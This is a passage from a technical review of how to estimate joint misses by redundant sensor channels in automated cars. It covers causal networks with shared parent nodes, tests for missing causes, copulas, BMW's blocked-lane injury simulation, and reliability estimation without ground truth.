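3. Calculate a p-value, which is roughly the share of objects in the first set with an outcome at least as improbable.
4. Flag a scene if more than 5% of its objects have a p-value of 5% or less.
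5. Have experts examine the flagged scenes and name conditions that the network lacks.
6. Add a candidate to the network, refill the tables and count the flagged scenes again.

The procedure flagged under 4% of scenes on average, few enough for people to examine. In a test of the node for misses, the experts named new conditions in 33 scenes but found no explanation in 29. Traffic density and vehicle size came up most often, in 20 scenes each. In eight scenes, the experts blamed errors in the labels.

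The last step showed which suggestions improved the network:

| New parent | Node it affects | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | Misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density | Occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density | Reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Motorway or town | Misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle parked, stopped or moving | Misses | +29.0% | Rejected |

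Traffic density thus became a shared parent of occlusion and misses, this time based on real data. The retest also gave grounds for rejecting the vehicle's activity, a plausible cause that the experts had named in 11 scenes. The result for towns is inconclusive because only 863 of about 200,000 data points came from them.

Adee and colleagues point out that a third variable might explain the apparent effect of traffic density. They could not test some other suggested causes, such as cars loaded on a trailer, because the data had no labels for them. The study covers only one lidar detector, so to find causes shared by several channels, engineers would have to repeat the procedure for each channel or apply it directly to joint misses.

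Slice discovery automates part of this work by searching for groups of similar inputs on which a network performs badly. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* is about finding such groups along dimensions people can understand, which makes them more useful in a safety argument. An engineer can turn "pedestrians in dark clothing at night" into a parent node, but can do little with a cluster of images that share no describable feature.

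A high error rate on one kind of image does not show why the errors occur. Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, note that a network may do badly on a certain kind of image because it saw too few of them in training. More training images would help in that case, but not if the sensor never recorded the necessary detail. The kind of image can serve as the parent node for calculating joint misses in either case.

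It also helps to search only for causes of dangerous errors. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) define patterns of errors over time, such as missing an object within 20 m in at least 30% of the images in a sequence. A distant car that disappears for one image would not count. They then split the rate of each dangerous pattern by the conditions that affect perception.

#### Learning the arrows from data

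Causal discovery programs try to infer the arrows from statistical dependence. Five quantities allow 29,281 possible graphs without loops, and ten allow about four quintillion. Adee and colleagues preferred experts partly because the number of graphs grows so fast, and partly because a program can only use quantities that someone has already labelled.

More data does not always settle the direction of an arrow. If glare causes misses by cameras A and B, the misses are independent once glare is known. They would also be independent given glare if A's misses caused glare and glare caused B's misses. An engineer can rule out the second graph by knowing that a camera's misses cannot cause glare, but not from the data alone. If nobody has recorded glare, the engineer also cannot tell from the misses alone whether a hidden cause affects both cameras or one camera affects the other.

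Simulation can help establish the direction of causation. Neurohr (2023), in *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions*, generates data in the driving simulator CARLA to estimate the causal effects of triggering conditions. In a simulator, researchers can change one condition and hold the others fixed, which is seldom possible on the road. They can only do this for conditions the simulator includes.

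### Testing for a missing parent

Counting joint misses among encounters in similar conditions also tests whether a list of causes is sufficient. If it is, the dependence between misses should disappear among encounters that match on every listed cause.

Suppose that two cameras encounter 100,000 pedestrians, 5,000 of them in glare. The last two columns of the table show two possible results with the same number of misses for each camera:

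| Group | Camera A misses | Camera B misses | Both miss, expected if independent | Both miss, first case | Both miss, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All encounters | 1,450 | 1,160 | 16.8 | 48 | 73 |
| Glare | 500 | 400 | 40 | 41 | 42 |
| No glare | 950 | 760 | 7.6 | 7 | 31 |

In the first case, the cameras seem strongly dependent overall, but the dependence disappears after grouping, so glare is enough to explain these data. In the second case, both cameras miss 31 pedestrians without glare, about four times the expected number. That is far too many to be a coincidence, so something other than glare must connect these misses.

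Suppose the analyst looks through the 31 recordings and finds that many show pedestrians half hidden behind parked vans, and that 1,900 of the encounters without glare are of this kind. Camera A missed 238 of these pedestrians and camera B missed 190, so independence predicts 23.8 joint misses, and the analyst counts 26. In the other encounters without glare, independence predicts 4.4 and the analyst counts five. A node for occlusion therefore explains most of the correlation that glare did not explain.

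Remaining dependence can have explanations other than a missing cause. The analyst may have recorded a known cause too coarsely, for example by treating mild and severe glare alike. Shared labelling errors can also produce false joint misses. If the analyst counts images instead of encounters, one pedestrian whom both cameras miss for three seconds can look like dozens of joint misses.

Grouping by the wrong quantity can even create dependence. Suppose a car brakes exactly when at least one of its two cameras detects a pedestrian. If the analyst groups encounters by whether the car braked, both cameras missed the pedestrian in every encounter without braking, and they never both missed in the encounters with braking, even if their misses were independent overall. The analyst should therefore group encounters by conditions that exist before detection, such as glare, and not by consequences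 of detection, such as braking.

### Correlated residuals and copulas

A count of joint misses uses little of the information in a test, because most encounters contain no miss. Detection distances are more informative, since every detected object provides a value for each channel. An engineer can predict each distance from the known factors and calculate the residual, which is the actual distance minus the predicted one. If two channels' residuals tend to be low on the same occasions, the known factors do not fully explain the dependence between the channels.

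Known factors often leave much of the variation unexplained. In one of BMW's examples, three factors account for about 48% of the variation in the logarithm of a sensor's detection distance. The remaining 52% could be noise that affects only this sensor, or could include influences that also affect other sensors. Only comparing residuals across channels can distinguish the two.

Werling and colleagues report correlated residuals within one channel. The camera software calculates an object's speed from its changing position, so errors in position and speed remain correlated even after the engineers have accounted for the known factors. The engineers know the mechanism in this case, but the same pattern between two separate channels would be a reason to look for a missing parent.

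If they cannot find the parent, they can still include the dependence in the calculation by using a copula. A copula describes how quantities vary together, separately from how each varies by itself:

1. Convert every residual to its rank between 0 and 1, so that 0.01 means one of the worst 1% for that channel.
2. Fit a model to the pairs of ranks. The Gaussian copula, which BMW uses for scene factors, needs one correlation for each pair.
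3. Draw artificial pairs of ranks from the model.
4. Convert the ranks back into errors and use them in the simulation.

The Gaussian copula is convenient, but even when it fits ordinary errors well, it may understate how often two channels have extreme errors together. With a correlation of 0.5, it implies that when one channel's result is among its worst 1%, the other's is also among its worst 1% about 13% of the time. For the worst 0.01%, the figure is only about 2.3%, and it continues to fall towards zero as the results become more extreme. A shared cause such as thick fog may do the opposite, making the most extreme errors the ones that both channels are most likely to share.

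Like a beta factor, a copula represents dependence without identifying its cause, so it cannot predict what will happen on a foggier route. It improves on a general default because engineers estimate it from the system's own errors, after removing the part that known causes explain.

### Finding dependence without labels

Checking for joint misses normally requires someone to label every object. In *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015) show that the classifiers' outputs alone are sometimes enough to detect dependence. Their method applies to yes-or-no classifiers.

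If the classifiers err independently once the true answer is known, their agreement follows a simple pattern. The covariance between classifiers i and j, which measures how much their answers vary together, is then a product of one number for each classifier: rᵢⱼ = vᵢvⱼ. For any four classifiers, it follows that

r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₄ × r₃₂.

Suppose that r₁₂ and r₁₄ are 0.30, while r₃₄ and r₃₂ are 0.20. The products r₁₂r₃₄ and r₁₄r₃₂ are then both 0.06, as independence predicts. If the first two classifiers share a source of errors that raises r₁₂ to 0.45, the first product becomes 0.09 and the two are no longer equal. Jaffe and colleagues add up such differences for each pair of classifiers, and a high total indicates that the pair is dependent.

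One method models the dependence between classifiers with hidden yes-or-no quantities that sit between the true answer and the classifiers. Classifiers connected to the same hidden quantity can make the same mistakes, so it acts as an unnamed shared parent. In a competition with more than 100 classifiers for detecting DNA mutations, the method found groups of strongly dependent classifiers. These groups resembled those the researchers found using the true answers.

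The method is hard to apply to a car with three channels because each comparison needs at least four classifiers, although engineers could add several versions of each channel's software during testing. More fundamentally, the method cannot detect a cause that affects all classifiers alike. If they all depend on one hidden quantity, the equation holds exactly as it does when they are independent, and Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish these cases. When every channel misses a pedestrian, the outputs agree, and only an outside source can show that they are wrong.

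### Causes that nobody has met

All of these methods depend on past experience. Experts list causes they know or can imagine, and tests reveal causes that were present during the tests, so both could miss a new kind of vehicle that appears on the roads next year. Abrecht and colleagues argue that no description of a car's operating conditions can include every relevant property of the world, and that the world changes. Werling and colleagues add that automated cars might themselves change how often dangerous situations occur.

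Supporters of parent nodes can reply that the list does not need to be complete if the model includes an "other" state, as Gansch and Adee's network does for unforeseen objects. ISO 21448 likewise requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. However, developers cannot reliably estimate the probability of an "other" state, or its effect on each channel, from experience with familiar objects.

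A second reply is that developers can discover new causes after release, which is why ISO 21448 also requires field monitoring. A condition that arises once in a million hours would almost certainly not occur in 2,000 hours of test driving, but a fleet driving ten million hours a year would encounter it about ten times a year. BMW assigns a team to analyse its fleet's emergency manoeuvres around the clock and has criteria for shutting the system down in regions or on stretches of road where unexpected incidents accumulate.

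Monitoring works best for problems that the car detects. If all channels miss a pedestrian who then steps out of the way, the car makes no emergency manoeuvre and may record nothing unusual. Developers can find some of these cases later in the recordings. For example, if a car first detects a stationary obstacle at 20 m, the recording shows that every channel missed it at 50 m, and engineers can examine why. Obstacles that no channel ever detects leave no such trace, so developers can learn of them only from a collision or another source of information.

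The third reply is to add an allowance for unnamed causes, such as a beta factor on the misses that the known causes do not explain. The test for a missing parent can help to set the size of this allowance. In the second case above, the analyst expected about 68 joint misses from glare and occlusion together and counted 73. The difference could easily be chance, but the count is also compatible with a true average of up to about 89, so the analyst cannot exclude about 20 further joint misses per 100,000 encounters from unnamed causes. That figure covers only causes present during the test, so an allowance for later ones remains a matter of judgement.

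## Can the probabilities be estimated when joint failures are rare?

A list of shared causes gives an engineer the rows of a probability table, but the probabilities in those rows take a long time to estimate because good components rarely fail. Berk and colleagues calculated in 2017 that engineers would have to drive for 19.2 million hours without an error, or about 2,200 years continuously, to show with 95% probability that one sensor makes fewer than one safety-relevant error in 10 million hours.

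The calculation treats the error rate as unknown, with a probability distribution that narrows as error-free hours accumulate. After t such hours, the rate has a 95% probability of being below 1.92/t. The figure 1.92 depends on the engineers' starting distribution. If they start by treating all rates as equally plausible, the figure becomes 3.0 and the drive takes 30 million hours. With the original starting distribution, a single error during the drive would raise the requirement to 39 million hours.

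A sensor that only just meets the target would probably fail this test, because it has a 15% chance of completing 19.2 million hours without an error. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need an error rate about 18 times lower than the target.

Berk and colleagues warn engineers against reading a 5% significance level as a 5% chance of releasing an unsafe system. In their example, one in five tested designs meets the target, half of these pass a conventional significance test, and 5% of the inadequate designs pass by luck. About 29% of the designs that pass are then inadequate.

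Demonstrating that a complete perception system meets a target of one error in a billion hours takes about two billion hours of testing. Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018) show in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* how far redundancy could reduce this. With three independent sensors and two-of-three voting, each sensor is allowed to err about 1.5 times in 1,000 hours, which takes roughly 1,000 hours to demonstrate. But if the sensors' errors have a correlation of 0.01, the same formulas give about 57 million hours.

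The short test also assumes that all three sensors are working. Berk and colleagues give cameras at night and dirty lidars as examples of when this may not hold, and suggest calculating with three sensors for, say, 80% of the time and two for the remaining 20%. Suppose each working sensor misses one object in 1,000. If two sensors must still agree when only two are working, the system misses an object whenever either sensor does. Overall, it then misses about 40 objects in 100,000, compared with 0.3 if all three sensors always work.

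### Fewer trials in every row

BMW estimates a miss probability as (failures + 1) / (trials + 2), which is equivalent to adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the real trials. The imaginary failure barely changes the estimate in a large test, but it changes it a lot once engineers split the data by cause.

Suppose two cameras each encounter 1,000 pedestrians in separate tests, 20 of them in glare, and miss none:

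| Data | Encounters per camera | Estimated miss probability | Both miss, if independent within the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not split | 1,000 | 1/1002 = 0.10% | 1 in a million |
| Glare | 20 | 1/22 = 4.5% | 2,066 in a million |
| No glare | 980 | 1/982 = 0.10% | 1 in a million |
| Glare and no glare combined | 1,000 | 0.19% | 42 in a million |

Splitting the data nearly doubles the estimate for one camera and multiplies the estimate for both failing together by 42, although neither camera has missed anyone. Almost all of the increase comes from the 20 encounters in glare. With 50 equally common conditions instead of two, every row would contain 20 encounters and the overall estimate for one camera would be 4.5%.

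When a row has few observations, the estimate depends largely on the starting assumption. Another standard choice adds half a failure and half a success instead of one of each. This gives each camera a miss rate of 0.5/21, or 2.4%, in glare, and reduces the estimate for joint misses in glare by a factor of almost four.

If the engineers test one camera and install two of the same type, both have the same unknown miss probability in glare, so the uncertainty about it is shared. The average of its square is 2/(22 × 23), or about 0.4%, nearly twice the 0.2% they would get by squaring its average, 1/22. By squaring the average, they would underestimate joint misses even if the cameras erred independently at any given miss probability.

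Engineers can collect more data in the conditions that have too few examples, because joint misses are rare on the road as a whole but not in the condition that causes them. In the original glare example, each camera misses 20% of pedestrians in glare, so 1,000 staged encounters in glare would produce about 200 misses by each camera and 40 joint misses. On the road, it would take 50,000 encounters to meet glare 1,000 times. The engineers can then weight the staged results by the 2% frequency of glare, which they can get from weather records or fleet data.

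Estimating the joint miss rate with a network also takes less data than counting joint misses, provided the network's assumption of conditional independence holds. In 10,000 road encounters, the two cameras jointly miss about eight pedestrians, so an estimate from the count has a typical error of 35%. Estimating the frequency of glare and each camera's miss rate in glare, then multiplying them, gives a typical error of about 21%. Matching that by counting would take nearly three times as many encounters.

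Assuming independence saves more data as the cameras improve, but the assumption also becomes harder to test. If each camera missed only 2% of pedestrians in glare, counting shared misses would take about 25 times as many encounters, and at 0.1% about 500 times as many. At 0.1%, independent cameras would both miss the pedestrian in only one in a million glare encounters, so engineers could hardly check whether the cameras' misses in glare are independent.

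### The range left by separate tests

Without an assumption about dependence, we can learn little about joint misses from testing each channel separately. If two channels miss objects with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and both are small, the probability that both miss can be anything from zero to the smaller of the two. In the glare example, each camera misses 0.498% of pedestrians, so the probability of a joint miss could be as high as 0.498%, about 200 times the 0.0025% calculated under independence.

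The range is even wider for a voter. Three such cameras with two-of-three voting could miss up to 0.75% of pedestrians, which is worse than one camera alone. This maximum occurs when every pedestrian missed by one camera is also missed by exactly one other, and the three possible pairs are equally common.

Splitting the two cameras' results by glare does not narrow the range. Both cameras could miss the same 20% of pedestrians in glare and the same 0.1% otherwise, which again gives 0.498% overall. The network's figure of 8.0 in 10,000 comes from assuming that misses are independent within each condition, and testing the cameras separately cannot confirm this, however finely an engineer divides the results.

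Splitting does help if the channels have different weaknesses. For example, one of the cameras could be paired with a radar that misses 0.498% of pedestrians with or without glare. The joint miss rate cannot exceed the radar's 0.498% in glare or the camera's 0.1% without glare. The upper limit for all encounters is therefore 0.02 × 0.498% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or 0.11%, less than a quarter of the limit without splitting. This benefit of diverse sensors doesn't depend on assuming that their errors are independent.

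Testing both channels together in the worst condition narrows the range further. If both cameras miss the same 4% of pedestrians in staged glare tests, glare contributes 8.0 joint misses in 10,000 encounters. Misses outside glare add between zero and 9.8, so the total lies between 8.0 and 17.8, instead of between zero and 49.8.

Limits on the joint miss rate are useful when the requirement is modest. They can't justify claiming a joint miss rate of one in a million for channels that each miss one object in 1,000, because the upper limit stays near the channels' own miss rates until someone tests the channels together.

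### BMW's blocked lane from data to injuries

The partially blocked lane, where a stopped car protrudes into the automated car's path, is the most complete public example of how to fill a network from several sources. Werling and colleagues use BMW's existing customer cars to learn about the scene, but these cars carry older sensors, so they can't show how well the new ones perform. The performance data come from a test track:

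1. Estimate from customer cars how often the situation occurs and how speed, orientation, sideways offset and the depth of the intrusion vary together. Fit separate distributions for cars and trucks.
2. Draw 1,000 combinations of these factors and re-enact each on the track.
3. Use the outright misses to estimate each channel's miss probability, and the other runs to predict its detection distance from the scene.
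4. Draw an artificial encounter from parents to children: first the type of vehicle, then the scene, then a detection distance for each channel and an error in braking.
5. Calculate the collision speed and the resulting probability of injury.
6. Repeat the last two steps 100,000 times and average the injury probabilities.

Most of the fleet correlations are weak. The strongest, 0.24, is between how far the stopped vehicle intrudes into the lane and how far it is offset to the side.

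The calculation of collision speed needs no random draw. Each channel requests braking at the safe distance or at its detection distance, whichever is shorter. Two-of-three voting means that the middle of the three trigger distances counts. If d is the distance left when the brakes engage, v the initial speed and a the deceleration, the collision speed is

√(v² − 2ad),

or zero if the car can stop in time. The following detection distances are illustrative. The car brakes at BMW's 7 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, and control errors are left aside:

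| Speed | Detection distances of the three channels | Voter triggers at | Collision speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 40 m, 24 m, 18 m | 24 m | 28 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 40 m, 18 m, no detection | 18 m | 43 km/h |
| 45 km/h | 40 m, 18 m, no detection | 17 m | 0 km/h |

Late detection therefore differs from failure. Werling and colleagues keep the distances continuous because a pass-or-fail threshold would treat a collision at 28 km/h the same as one in which the car never braked. The last row shows that a lower speed can also compensate for a missed detection.

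The simulated probability of a severe or fatal injury is 5.6 in 100,000 encounters. At one encounter every 50 hours, that is 1.12 injuries per million hours. In the example, human drivers cause 0.15 such injuries per million hours across all situations in this kind of traffic, and that rate is the budget for the whole system. The rate from the blocked lane alone is 7.5 times the budget, which Werling and colleagues describe as about one order of magnitude too high.

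The simulation's 95% interval is 5.6 ± 1.1 in 100,000. Averaging injury probabilities makes the interval narrower than counting simulated injuries would; counting would need about 1.9 million encounters for the same precision. However, the interval covers only sampling error. If the network is wrong, drawing ten million samples would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

#### What the sensitivity analysis recommends

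A sensitivity analysis examines which inputs affect the result most, and here it is the automated car's speed. At higher speeds, all three channels detect the obstacle at shorter distances, and the car needs more room to stop and hits the obstacle harder. More accurate brake control would barely improve the result.

In the fleet data, the stopped car is usually there because traffic in the next lane is congested. Werling and colleagues therefore limit how much faster the automated car may drive than traffic in that lane, and adjust the limit until the simulated risk fits the budget. They reject two other remedies. If the channels confirmed detections more quickly, the system would be less protected against false braking, and if BMW lowered the system's maximum operating speed, drivers could use it much less often.

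Besides adding up risk, the network shows that one intervention on speed reduces several dangers at once, because speed is a shared parent of all three detection distances and also affects the stopping distance. A beta factor estimated from the three sensors' failures would not have identified traffic in the next lane as relevant.

#### Dependence inside and outside the network

The network includes the shared effects of speed, offset, orientation and vehicle type. But it treats outright misses as independent, along with the variation in detection distance that the scene does not explain.

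How outright misses are modelled could matter more than the simulated total suggests. If the channels miss independently, two or more miss the stopped car about 1.1 times in 100,000, so joint misses can account for at most a fifth of the simulated injuries. If joint misses were 20 times as common, 1,000 track runs would probably not reveal it. Yet if one collision in ten caused a severe or fatal injury, the extra misses would add about 0.42 such injuries per million hours, nearly three times the budget for all situations. Driving more slowly past congested lanes would reduce the harm, but the remaining risk cannot be estimated from the simulation without a value for the dependence between misses.

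Werling and colleagues state that they chose the numbers in their examples to explain the method, which made them somewhat less realistic. They also report that BMW's fleet has operated within expected norms. The examples are therefore good evidence that the calculation is practical, but they don't measure how often BMW's sensors fail together.

### Making rare failures common

Staged tests and simulation produce more failures than ordinary driving. Berk and colleagues (2018) see track tests as partly reproducible and cheaper than road tests, but engineers must already know the important conditions and be able to measure them. Road tests automatically include unknown conditions if the routes are representative, but they are the most expensive option, partly because someone has to establish what was really there.

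In a simulation, engineers can change how often a condition occurs and correct for the change afterwards. This is called importance sampling, and it is one of the techniques Werling and colleagues recommend for simulations with the car's real software, which run too slowly for millions of repetitions. In the glare example, an engineer could simulate glare in half of 10,000 encounters instead of 2%. The cameras would jointly miss about 200 pedestrians in the 5,000 glare encounters. Each miss counts as 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 of a miss, so the estimate is still 8 in 10,000. The typical error falls from 35% to 7%.

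Splitting methods break a rare event into a series of more common steps. Berk and colleagues use a similar decomposition for errors that persist over several measurements, since a single faulty measurement seldom causes harm:

rate of three errors in a row = rate of first errors × P(second, given first) × P(third, given first two).

Suppose a sensor that measures every 0.05 seconds begins a series of errors once an hour. If successive errors were independent, two in a row would occur about once in 72,000 hours. If one error in ten continues into the next measurement, two in a row occur once every ten hours. Engineers can measure the one-in-ten figure from a few hundred hours of driving, but observing long series of errors directly would take much longer.

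Both techniques require a simulator or test that reproduces how sensors fail. The fault-injection software of Possenti and colleagues, for example, supplies many disturbances, but it doesn't provide their frequencies on the road or the dependence between sensors.

Extrapolating from ordinary errors has a similar weakness. BMW's regression assumes that the remaining errors in the logarithm of detection distance follow a normal distribution, and a plot of the test results supports this. A normal distribution puts about three cases in 100,000 more than four standard deviations below the average, while a distribution with the same standard deviation but heavier tails (Student's t with five degrees of freedom) puts about 180 there. With 1,000 track runs, engineers can check the middle of the distribution well but have very little data on the late detections that cause collisions.

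### Learning error rates without knowing the truth

Labelling objects is one of the main costs of road tests. In *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019) asked whether engineers could avoid labelling by comparing redundant sensors with each other. If so, ordinary cars with human drivers could collect the data without reference sensors. Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2020) pursued the idea for automated cars in *Exploiting Redundancy for Reliability Analysis of Sensor Perception in Automated Driving Vehicles*.

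The method considers a small region around the car at successive moments. Whether the region contains an object is a hidden parent node, and each sensor's report is a child. The engineers do not observe the parent, but they can count how often each combination of reports occurs. If the sensors err independently once the true state is known, the probability of a combination is

P(object) × P(reports | object) + P(no object) × P(reports | no object),

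where each probability of the reports is a product with one factor per sensor. The engineers look for the detection and false-alarm probabilities that best explain the observed counts.

Three sensors produce eight combinations of reports, which provide seven independent frequencies. There are also seven unknowns: the probability that an object is present, and each sensor's detection and false-alarm probabilities. Estimating these uses all seven frequencies, so engineers can't also test whether the sensors err independently. Five sensors provide 31 frequencies for 11 unknowns, so engineers could also estimate some forms of dependence.

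Berk and colleagues recovered the correct reliabilities on synthetic data when their model of dependence was adequate. They say the main challenge is checking whether the model is adequate without a reference truth.

Results from real sensors are less precise. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* (Kryda, Berk and colleagues, 2021) compared estimates for five overlapping sensors with a reference from high-resolution lidar and human labels. The estimates were of the right order of magnitude but did not match the reference exactly. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) added a step that converts lists of detected objects into "object" or "no object" for each region, and applied the method to Waymo data. Some estimates were close, but the results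 were not robust to changes in the method's parameters.

An order-of-magnitude estimate may be enough to notice that one sensor has deteriorated. It is less useful for a redundant system, because an engineer who underestimates each of two channels' miss rates by a factor of three will underestimate their product by a factor of nine.

The more serious problem is a shared error that the model leaves out. Suppose that three sensors check a region a million times and that an object is present in 100,000 cases. A shared cause makes all three miss 2,000 of these objects. Each sensor misses 1% of the rest independently, and there are no false alarms. The engineers cannot distinguish the 2,000 joint misses from empty road. A model with 98,000 objects and independent miss rates of 1% fits all the counts, although each sensor actually misses about 3% of the objects. Under this model, all three sensors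 would miss an object together only about once in ten such tests.

The result can be worse if the shared cause affects only two of the sensors. Suppose low sun makes two cameras miss the 2,000 objects, while a radar detects 1,980 of them. The counts fit a model in which the cameras are excellent and the radar produced 1,980 false alarms. An engineer who accepted this model would wrongly distrust the radar.

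Recording the sun's position would help, though someone would first have to suspect that it matters. If the radar's apparent false alarms occur mainly in low sun, which should not affect a radar, the cameras are more likely to be wrong.

### Three methods on a second route

The three ways of handling dependence need different data, and their errors tend to go in different directions:

| Method | Data it needs | Likely error in the estimated joint miss rate |
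|---|---|---|
| Independence | Each channel's miss rate | Too low if the channels share weaknesses, too high if their weaknesses are opposite |
| One number, such as a beta factor | Each channel's miss rate, plus a number measured on joint failures or borrowed from another system | Too low where shared causes are more common than where the number came from, too high where they are rarer |
| Parent nodes | How often each condition occurs, and each channel's miss rate in it | Too low if a shared cause is missing, too high if cautious estimates fill thinly tested rows |

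The two errors of a network with parent nodes can partly cancel, but only by luck. Adding causes, the usual way to correct one error, makes the other worse because each added cause divides the data into smaller groups. An engineer should therefore report how much of a calculated joint miss rate comes from observed misses and how much from the imaginary failure added to each row.

A dataset could settle which method predicts best if it covered two routes with different conditions. Engineers would fit all three methods on one route, then predict the joint misses on the other after remeasuring each channel's miss rate there. In the glare example, suppose glare is present 2% of the time on the original route and 0.2% on the new one. For 100,000 encounters on the new route, the predictions would be:

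- 0.2 joint misses under independence,
- 8 with a parent node for glare,
- 22 with a beta factor measured on the original route.

These predictions are far enough apart for one count to distinguish them.

The dataset would need independent records of object positions and conditions, along with each channel's output before software merges the outputs. It must also include encounters in which the car did not react, because many joint misses cause no reaction.

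A dataset of this size would be enough for detectors that miss one object in a few hundred. If a system's channels jointly miss one object in a million, observing 100 joint misses would take about 100 million encounters. At BMW's rate of one blocked lane every 50 hours, that is five billion hours of driving. A million cars driven 300 hours a year would need about 17 years to accumulate those hours, and the software would change many times in that period.
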